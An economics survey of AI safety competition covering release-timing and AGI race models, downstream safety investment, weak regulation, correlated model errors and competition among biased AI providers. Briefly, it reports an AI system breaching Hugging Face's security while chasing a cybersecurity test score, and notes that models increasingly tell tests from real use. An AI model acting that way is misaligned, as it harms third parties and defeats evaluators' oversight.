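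### When a sole developer gets the timing right

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) develop a fuller version of this game in *AI Safety and Competition*. They start with a single developer and two periods. The developer's system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns the developer 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe system causes harm of D, of which the developer pays L.

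If the firm releases in the first period, everyone finds out whether the system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. If the firm waits, it runs a test that never raises a false alarm but detects an unsafe system only with probability β. With a weight of δ on the second period, the firm expects

early release: (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

waiting: δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], or zero if this is negative.

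For example, suppose λ is 0.25, L is 4 and δ is 1. Early release is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.55 if the test catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems, but only 0.35 if it catches 60 per cent, so the firm waits only for the better test. When the two periods count equally, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems never affects the decision, and the firm either releases at once or never releases.

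Testing AI is becoming harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. In the economic model, this lowers β, so the firm gains less by waiting.

Society's calculation has the same form, with 1 + C in place of 1 and D in place of L, so the firm's timing is socially right when L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain 2 for every 1 that the firm earns, the firm receives a third of the benefits and should pay for a third of the harm. If the harm is 12, its liability should be 4, as in the example.

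If the firm instead pays only 2, it releases the system immediately even when the 80 per cent test is available, although society would be better off if it waited. If it pays the full 12 and has only the 60 per cent test, it never releases the system, although society would gain from immediate release. A sole developer can thus be too hasty or too cautious, depending on how its share of the harm compares with its share of the benefits.

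### The advantage of going first

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. The firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market, a share k, if its system proves safe. They attribute this advantage partly to feedback from users' data and AI-assisted research, and partly to switching costs once an AI agent has learned a customer's habits.

The firms' risks may also be correlated, because AI systems increasingly rely on the same methods and a few underlying models. With a correlation of ρ, the probability that both systems are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

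If tests are perfect, both firms release early when the gain from going first exceeds the loss from releasing early. The gain is δ(k − ½) times the probability that both systems are safe. The loss is λL − (1 − λ), which Choi and colleagues assume is positive. They call this a race to the bottom because the firms would earn more together by waiting.

If firms that release together share the early market, they also share the early loss. Two early firms would then lose 0.5 each and earn 3.5, whereas in the earlier example each lost 1 in full. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, both firms might wait, or both might release early because each fears the other will. With the 6–4 split, a firm whose rival waits earns 4 by waiting and 3.8 by releasing. If its rival releases, it earns 3.5 by releasing too and 3.2 by waiting. A false rumour about a rival's launch could be enough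 to make both release early.

A race is more likely when the firms' risks are correlated. Going first helps a firm only if both systems turn out to be safe, because if only one is safe, its developer gets the whole market regardless of who went first. With λ at 0.2, the probability that both are safe is 0.64 if the risks are independent and 0.8 if they are identical. Suppose the first firm would keep 64 per cent of a market worth 10, and each firm that releases early again loses 1. The gain from going first is 0.9 with independent risks and 1.1 with identical ones, so it exceeds the loss, and the firms race, only when the risks are identical.

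*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that when models improve the longer a firm works on them, competing firms release them strictly before the date that would be best for society.

### Waiting for a rival to experiment

Competition can also make firms release too late, at least from their own point of view. If two systems share the same faults and tests are imperfect, a firm can learn whether its own system is safe by waiting to see what happens to its rival's.

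Suppose the market is worth 10 in each period, the systems are again safe with probability 0.8, and an unsafe release costs 45 in compensation. Early release then brings in 8 and costs 9 on average, the same loss of 1 as before. Suppose also that tests catch 90 per cent of unsafe systems and that going first secures only 51 per cent of the market.

If both firms wait, each runs its own test, and there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of them misses a fault. After expected compensation, each earns about 3.15. If only one releases early, it earns 3.08, while its rival learns the truth by watching and earns 3.92. If both release early, they earn 3.5 each. Each firm earns more by waiting whatever the other does, so neither releases early, and together they earn 6.3 instead of the 7 they would earn if both did.

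However, the public bears part of the risk of that experiment. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm to society is very large and the two periods count about equally, it is best that nobody releases early. In that case, society loses nothing when firms wait, and the concern is that they will race to release.

Which distortion arises depends on the risk and the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues consider the case where liability equals one period's profit. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises from 50 per cent, firms first race, then wait for one another, and above about 73 per cent agree that nobody should release early. At 60 per cent, firms race only if the first to release would keep more than three quarters of the market, or if fear of missing out starts a race. With a higher liability, the same outcomes would occur at lower levels of risk.

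Better tests can make early release a mistake before they become good enough to prevent it. When tests are poor, early release may be the best way for both firms to learn. As tests improve, both firms would do better if both waited, but each may still release early to protect its market share.

### Dividing money between speed and safety

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can test a system but cannot make it safer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that can make their systems safer. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe if it does.

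When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

Firms keep racing because a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that stayed out. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 20. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the winner expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If a crowded race raises the risk to 40 per cent, the winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that stands aside while an equally risky rival wins expects −0.4 × 20 = −8, so it would rather win, even though everyone would be better off if nobody raced. Dziuda gives this as the reason firms would continue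 in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. According to the article, this may also explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the same technology.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Suppose a firm spends 6 units on speed and 4 on safety, and then receives 2 more. Its AGI will arrive sooner whether it moves to 7 and 5 or to 9 and 3, but it will be safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. A plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from AGI spends part of the money on protecting that gain,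 while a firm that races only to avoid losing spends it on keeping up.

A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race but increase it in a race between two or three firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, because the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about this.

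The model also suggests that a firm can get its rivals to slow down by convincing them that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, since they then have less to fear from it. A cautious AGI project run by a government could have the same effect.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

In all these models, the first firm to reach the market gains an advantage, but the size of that advantage differs between AI products. ChatGPT was early and still has the most users, which is consistent with a large first-mover advantage among consumers. Businesses that pay for AI models by the query can often switch between them, and Anthropic has come close to OpenAI's revenue despite starting later. A split of 7 to 3 is therefore more plausible for a personal assistant that remembers its user than for a model that summarises invoices.

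A developer can gain an advantage from AI-assisted research without releasing its model, so rules that delay release would not affect this race. The developer might also be taking risks with an untested model inside the company.

The models also leave out customers who value safety. In the release example, if one in seven of the early firm's customers would prefer a tested product, the split changes from 7–3 to 6–4, and both firms wait. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that AI companies' business models may lead their customers to demand more or less safety. For instance, a developer that sells to banks will probably face harder questions about safety than one with a free, ad-funded chatbot.

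But demand for safety can also push firms to release earlier. Choi and colleagues point out that a firm that released early and is still in the market has proved that its system is safe, while a newcomer usually has not. If customers pay extra for that proof, releasing first becomes more valuable.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can raise standards through what he calls a race to the top. He says new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and it mostly concerns recruitment. Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is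 ahead of them, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Reducing the number of developers may not help if much of the harm falls on other people. In the example with compensation of 45, a sole developer waited because early release would lose money. If the courts made it pay only 30, early release would bring in 8 and cost 6 on average. The sole developer would then release early, and so would firms in a market of two or ten. Competition changes the timing only when early release is unprofitable for the industry as a whole but profitable for a firm that takes customers from others. A sole developer has one further reason to delay, because many buyers of its new model would otherwise have paid for its old one (the replacement effect).

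Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot do this. It therefore has more reason to wait, because the main advantage of early release over testing is that the firm can learn from a failure and withdraw the system in time.

### What developers have done

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable, and some allow exceptions when competitors act recklessly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would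 not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small.

These clauses make each company's caution depend on its rivals' caution. They could discourage a rival from cutting corners, since it would gain less if everyone else followed. But they also let the least careful developer lower standards at other companies, much as fear of missing out does in Choi and colleagues' model. The argument that one more risky system adds little danger is weaker when the systems have different faults. If each of two systems has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, releasing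 the second raises the chance of at least one disaster from 20 to 36 per cent.

Developers have sometimes slowed down despite the competition. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its model training after an AI system caused a security breach at the software company Hugging Face while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test.

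In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next frontier Claude model. The delay, of at least six weeks, moved the start to January and did not follow an incident. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

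*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A company that cared only about profit would probably not give that up voluntarily unless it expected to gain from a better reputation or from rivals slowing down as well.

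The benefit to everyone else may be much smaller, since other companies can keep working while one delays. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) presents the views of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so Lifland expects international coordination would be necessary.

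Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of earlier slowdowns to Fortune (2026). He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify and that covered all the leading developers, instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies. Rivals would probably have to agree on such a plan, which could raise antitrust problems.

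## Who pays for safety when many firms build on a few models?

Developers in these races often reach the public through other companies' products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that answers customers with a rented language model. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, while the model provider has already collected its fee. Either company could have made the mistake less likely. The provider could have trained the model more carefully, which would have helped all its customers, or the agency could have trained it further on its own records, which would have helped only the agency.

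### One provider and many downstream firms

Tsoy's model has one provider and m competing downstream firms. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect for training, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the AI model. Next, each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the firms choose how much to sell.

The AI lowers a firm's production costs, but accidents add to them. With x units of effective safety data, each sale costs the firm

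a + b/x^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents when x is 1, and β is the speed at which data reduce that cost. If β is 1, twice the data means half the accident cost. A firm's own data count in full. The provider's data are less relevant to any one business, so n of its data points are worth only n^ρ of the firm's, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 general examples from the provider do as much for the travel agency as 100 of its own.

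Each firm has a target for safety data, (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), at which one more data point would cost as much as it saves. λ is the price of a data point, and A measures how much profit the firm gains for each small cut in its cost per sale. The firm counts the provider's data towards the target and collects only the rest. As long as firms still collect some data themselves, extra data from the provider saves them money but doesn't make their products safer.

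### Stronger rivalry and more rivals

The incentive A depends on the number of firms and on γ, the similarity of their products, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With market size times profit margin set to 1,

A = 2[2 + γ(m − 2)] / {(2 − γ)[2 + γ(m − 1)]²}.

If the firms instead chose their safety data jointly to maximise total profit, the incentive would be 2/[2 + γ(m − 1)]². The table uses γ = 0.5. The fourth column also includes the gain to buyers, and the last column assumes β = 1 and is scaled so that the two-firm level is 100.

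| Firms | Incentive of a competing firm (A) | Incentive under joint profit maximisation | Incentive counting buyers' gain | Safety data behind each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.320 | 0.560 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 83 |
| 10 | 0.189 | 0.047 | 0.178 | 67 |

In every row, a competing firm has a stronger incentive than under a joint plan, because part of its gain comes from its rivals. With five firms, a firm that cuts its cost gains 0.292 per unit, but the other four lose a combined 0.167, so the industry gains only 0.125. With ten firms, the private incentive is four times the joint one.

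Downstream firms invest more in safety when they compete than when the same firms form a cartel. But adding competitors lowers what each firm invests, because each sells less, as in Daughety and Reinganum's model of design costs.

The fourth column suggests that with more than seven firms, each invests more than the total benefit to buyers and sellers would justify. That result is fragile because Tsoy's main text leaves out harm to consumers that firms do not pay for, which an appendix adds. If better training could eliminate this harm, and the harm were greater than a thirteenth of what accidents cost the firms, ten firms would again be investing too little. If training cannot prevent some of the harm, safer products can cause more of it by attracting more use, which pushes the result back toward overinvestment.

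### What the provider gets back

The provider in Tsoy's model bears no accident costs. It invests in safety because a safer AI model is worth more to the firms, and bargaining gives the provider a share of that value.

For example, suppose that share is a half, paid as a flat subscription, and the provider's data points cost a twentieth as much as the firms'. ρ is again 0.5, and the other values are as in the table. With five firms, the provider collects 625 data points, which are worth as much to each firm as 25 of its own. Each firm then collects 58 itself, which brings it to the equivalent of 83.

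If the provider collected 2,500 points instead, they would be worth 50. The extra work would cost the same as 94 of the firms' data points, but each of the five firms could collect 25 fewer, saving 125. Together, the provider and the firms would be better off by 31. But the provider would recover only half of the 125 through its fees, less than the 94 it would spend, so it doesn't do the work. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for it, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has made its decision. In this case the firms make up the shortfall, so the result is wasteful but not dangerous.

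The provider's investment is worth more when it serves more firms, since the same training helps all of them. In the example, its contribution rises by 5 for each firm it serves. With ten firms it supplies 50 of the 67 units, and with thirteen or more it supplies every unit, so it alone determines how safe the products are. The safety level falls from 100 with two firms to 62 with thirteen. It then rises slightly as more firms arrive, reaching 64 with twenty, but never passes 68. With twenty firms, a level of 76 would maximise the benefit to buyers and sellers, so the provider's incomplete reward now makes the products less safe.

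Providers invest less when they charge by the token (a short piece of text), as they commonly do, than when they charge a subscription. A token fee raises a firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells less. With five firms, each dollar of token fees reduces a firm's profit by about $1.17, so the provider can collect less than it could with a subscription.

Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that access to the AI does not let any of them drive the others out of business. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more safety data, which is a serious limit for some kinds of safety work. A travel agency has a reason to pay for better advice about refunds, but almost none to pay for an AI that refuses to help build a weapon, because its customers will never ask for that help.

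The main text has a single provider. In an appendix, Tsoy suggests that several providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount, because a rival's offer gives a firm a better alternative but doesn't change how much extra safety is worth to the firm. That is plausible if one provider still serves everyone. But if twenty firms split equally between two providers, each provider's work benefits only ten of them. By the same formulas, each provider would supply 50 units, the firms would raise this to 51, and safety would be a fifth lower than with one provider. The firms would also stop at 51 if they all used a free model that nobody paid to improve.

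### Rules that bind only some of the companies

Regulators could require a minimum level of safety from the firms that sell to the public, since those firms know how they use the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement of this kind can make products less safe.

In the simplest version of the game, a general developer brings a model to safety level s₀ at a cost of s₀². A specialist then raises it to s₁ at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)², and the product earns revenue equal to s₁. If the two firms have agreed to split the revenue equally, the developer brings the model to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

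Now a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below what the two were already achieving. The developer can do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it no longer has any costs, so it is better off. The specialist earns only 0.005, which is still better than giving up the product. Safety falls to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety far more than one of 0.49.

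Stronger requirements on both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. A promise would not have been enough, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more, 0.3125, by stopping at 0.75. That would have left the developer with 0.125, less than it had at the start. The rule protects each company from the other doing too little, which may help explain why some firms ask for regulation.

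In Tsoy's model, unlike Laufer and colleagues', a minimum standard for the finished product never reduces anyone's investment, although a very strict one may lead firms not to use AI at all. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, the provider and its customers settle the fee after the provider has done its safety work, so a provider that saves its customers the cost of complying can charge them for that saving. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of revenue beforehand, so the developer gains nothing by reducing the specialist's costs. A provider that sells at a published price is probably closer to the second case, at least with small customers.

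Safety expectations can also differ between large and small providers. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an established developer that would suffer more from a scandal than a newcomer, because the public and regulators watch it more closely. Each developer trains its model for both performance and safety, which partly conflict, so the established developer gives up some performance no matter how much data it has.

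A newcomer with no safety constraint can match an established developer's performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established developer has an unlimited amount. Based on an estimate of the value of data from research on language models, doubling the established developer's data raises the newcomer's requirement by only about 68 per cent within a certain range, and hardly at all beyond it. The closer the two developers' safety standards are, the more data the newcomer needs.

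An exemption for small developers could thus bring in more competitors by letting them be less safe, while a uniform standard could protect the largest developers. But Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that newcomers win customers on performance alone. Downstream firms that pay for accidents, as in Tsoy's model, would have a reason to avoid a careless newcomer. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never make a model less useful. If that is right, newcomers gain no advantage from being less safe.

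### When everyone chooses the same system

So far the accidents have been separate events, such as one bad answer to one customer. A shared model can also fail for all its users at once. This correlation of risks makes a race to release more likely and creates a different problem for the people who choose the systems.

Suppose ten hospitals are choosing software to read scans. The best system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. The alternatives each have a 1.5 per cent chance and fail independently. A hospital loses 1 when its software fails, whatever happens elsewhere, so all ten sensibly buy the best system. If one hospital's software fails, its neighbours can take its patients, but if all ten fail together, nobody can, and patients lose a further 90. With all ten using the best system, the expected annual loss is 1 per cent of 100, or 1, compared with about 0.15 if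 every hospital had bought a different and slightly worse system. No hospital counts the extra risk that its own choice creates for patients elsewhere.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies this reasoning to finance, where individual firms can neither see their shared dependence on a few models nor remove it through their own controls. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named concentration among model providers as a possible source of systemic risk.

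Shared systems can do harm even when they work as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, both firms choose the algorithm even though both would do better if both used their own evaluators.

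A small example shows how this can happen. There are three applicants, and only one is good. A human evaluator ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 65 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 15 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants on the same list, so one of them hires her 85 per cent of the time. If each firm uses its own independent evaluator, the firm that chooses first hires her 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm has a 70 per cent chance of hiring her, so one of them hires her 88 per cent of the time.

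With human evaluators, each firm has a 44 per cent chance of hiring her. If one firm alone switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 47.5 per cent and its rival's falls to 42.25 per cent. The rival does slightly better by switching too, which leaves both at 42.5 per cent. Although the algorithm is the better tool, both firms end up worse off than they were with human evaluators because there is no longer a second opinion.

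The loss in this example is small, and Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the hiring model, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what self-interested firms achieve. This is reassuring about everyday decisions, provided the rankings are more often right than wrong about any two applicants. The proof adds up the value of the people hired, so it doesn't cover failures like the one in the hospital example, where the damage grows faster than the number of victims.

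The CrowdStrike outage was a failure of that kind. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. The update made the software try to read a twenty-first piece of data when it had only twenty, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. Even so, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

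A competition authority would not worry about a share of less than 1 per cent. The failure did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, banks and hospitals, on which many other people depended. Even cautious customers could not fully protect themselves. They could choose to run an older version of the program, but this kind of update went to everyone at once.

A provider could repair a hosted AI model more easily. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, gives rapid patching as a reason to expect less accumulated risk. It also points out that a provider can disrupt many businesses at once by retiring a model they rely on.

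### Would more suppliers help if their models are alike?

Buying from different companies protects customers only if those companies' products fail at different times. Early measurements show that language models' errors overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

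In one simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random from those tested, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so they were not necessarily all rejected by mistake.

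Combining models recovers less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so nine models provided about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could provide more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models did worse than the best single one, with 84 per cent correct against 90.5, although at least one model knew the answer to 98 per cent of the questions.

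Even these correlations can understate the risk that every model fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, about twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

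*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This probably exaggerates their similarity, because even sensible forecasters who work independently will all be badly wrong when something surprising happens. Some comparisons find less overlap. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) checked suspicious translations that four models had made from the ancient language Pali. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model had made one. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong answer, whereas a translator can go wrong in many ways. A second supplier may therefore be more useful for checking a long document than for answering a hard factual question.

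Switching between suppliers changes less than the number of companies suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, this happens with probability

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, shared errors rose slightly.

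The formula also shows that correlation alone is a poor guide to danger. Two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong 8.8 per cent of the time. If better models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time but have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong only 6.4 per cent of the time. Fewer people are harmed, even though the second model catches 36 per cent of the first model's mistakes instead of 56 per cent.

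Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for this pattern in trading decisions. Among seven models, more capable pairs behaved more alike, while having the same provider made no clear difference. Seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, so the evidence is thin. In simulated markets, the similarity helped when the models had accurate information, because they all pushed prices towards the true value. When every model received the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

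Their formula for a group of N models gives a rough idea of what extra suppliers are worth. The variance of the group's average error is

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²,

where σ² is the variance for one model. The second term does not shrink as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Going from one model to three therefore cuts the variance by about a third, to 0.014, and going from three to ten only brings it down to 0.011.

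More suppliers would help most against failures that start inside one company, such as a bad update, a break-in or a power cut at a data centre. They would help much less against mistakes that come from training on the same public text with similar methods, and may not help at all if they only resell the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this last point about insurers that buy from several vendors whose products share one underlying model. It adds that when the provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

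This complicates Tsoy's argument for a large provider. In the example with twenty firms, one provider supplied a safety level of 64 and two supplied 51, so the ordinary cost of accidents would be a quarter higher with two providers. But a faulty update from one of them would stop ten firms instead of twenty. Whether one provider or two is better depends on how much worse it is for twenty firms to fail together than for ten to fail on two separate occasions. The difference is probably small for travel agencies, but for hospitals or banks it could easily outweigh the extra accidents.

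Individual buyers have little reason to pay for a backup AI model. A bank that keeps one ready bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other banks and their customers. Insurers could in principle charge more to customers who depend on the same provider, but they have trouble setting the price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that hits many customers together.

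## Does choice among rival models produce better-aligned products?

Buying from several suppliers gives little protection when their models make the same mistakes. But when the models have different biases, a user who compares them may learn more than from any one alone. Courts rely on this idea when a judge trusts neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer completely, but expects each to bring out what the other would prefer to hide. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) works out when competition between AI providers should have the same effect.

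### Two biased advisers

In their courtroom example, a judge knows only that there is a two-thirds chance the defendant is guilty. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one is worth 1. The prosecutor gains 2 from convicting a guilty person, 1 from convicting an innocent one, and nothing from an acquittal. The defence lawyer gains 2 from an innocent person's acquittal, 1 from a guilty person's, and nothing from a conviction. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty.

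Suppose each lawyer behaves as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and about half of the guilty ones. When the judge hears "innocent", guilt and innocence are equally likely, and in this example she acquits when the odds are even. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer.

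Suppose the lawyers take each other into account. Half of the guilty defendants are going free, so the prosecutor earns only 2/3 on average. The prosecutor could earn 4/3 by telling the judge the truth, which would make every verdict correct and give the judge 2. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so whenever she averages less than 2, at least one of them would gain by being honest.

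### The general condition

To generalise the example, let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible truth. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages a convex hull. The condition therefore says that the user's goals lie within a distance ε of the convex hull of the providers' goals. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

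For example, a drug company might sponsor a medical model designed to help patients recover but also to get doctors to prescribe the company's own drugs. If every drug company sponsors a model, and each prescription is one company's gain and another's loss, the commercial biases cancel out when the models' aims are averaged, leaving the doctor's own aim of choosing the best treatment.

Collina and colleagues prove three results about equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model. One applies when a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best. In every equilibrium, she then does nearly as well with the biased models, losing at most 2ε, where ε is the mismatch between her payoff and a weighted average of the providers' payoffs. As in the courtroom, any provider could switch to complete honesty, and the outcome would be the same whichever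 one did. No provider would gain by switching, so honesty cannot raise the weighted average. Since the user's payoff is always within ε of that average, honesty cannot raise her payoff by more than 2ε.

Another result covers a less calculating user, who reports her beliefs truthfully and usually, but not always, picks the option that looks best. It assumes that her information overlaps with the models', so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The guarantee has little practical use because the proof relies on extremely long conversations. For a choice between two actions, its formulas guarantee an error below 0.1 in the user's estimates, with 99 per cent probability, only after about 600 trillion rounds. Real conversations may settle much faster, but the theorem does not show that they do.

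In the result closest to business practice, a buyer tests every model and then uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned supplier, whatever information she and the providers have. If she lost more, at least one provider would prefer the decisions she would make with honest advice, and could win her over by offering it.

Providers in this theoretical model care about what the user does but earn nothing from being selected, so subscription fees would give them an extra reason to serve her well. But she must be able to tell which AI model serves her best, and reputation is a poor guide when users cannot judge advice even after following it.

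### Do real models meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues looked for suitable weights in three sets of data. In one test, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its scores as the user's values. They then rephrased the instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect versions of that person. The best weighted combination of these versions had a mean squared error 52 per cent lower than the best single version's.

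For films, the target was human viewers' average rating. The error fell by 71 per cent when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75 per cent when they only had to be non-negative. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by less, by about 31 per cent for ethics and by roughly half for films. A simple average of the film ratings was worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered.

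The opinion polls used real people's answers and nine separate language models. Across four surveys, with 50 people sampled from each, weighted combinations of the models came closer to individuals' answers than the best single model did. Errors generally fell as more models became available.

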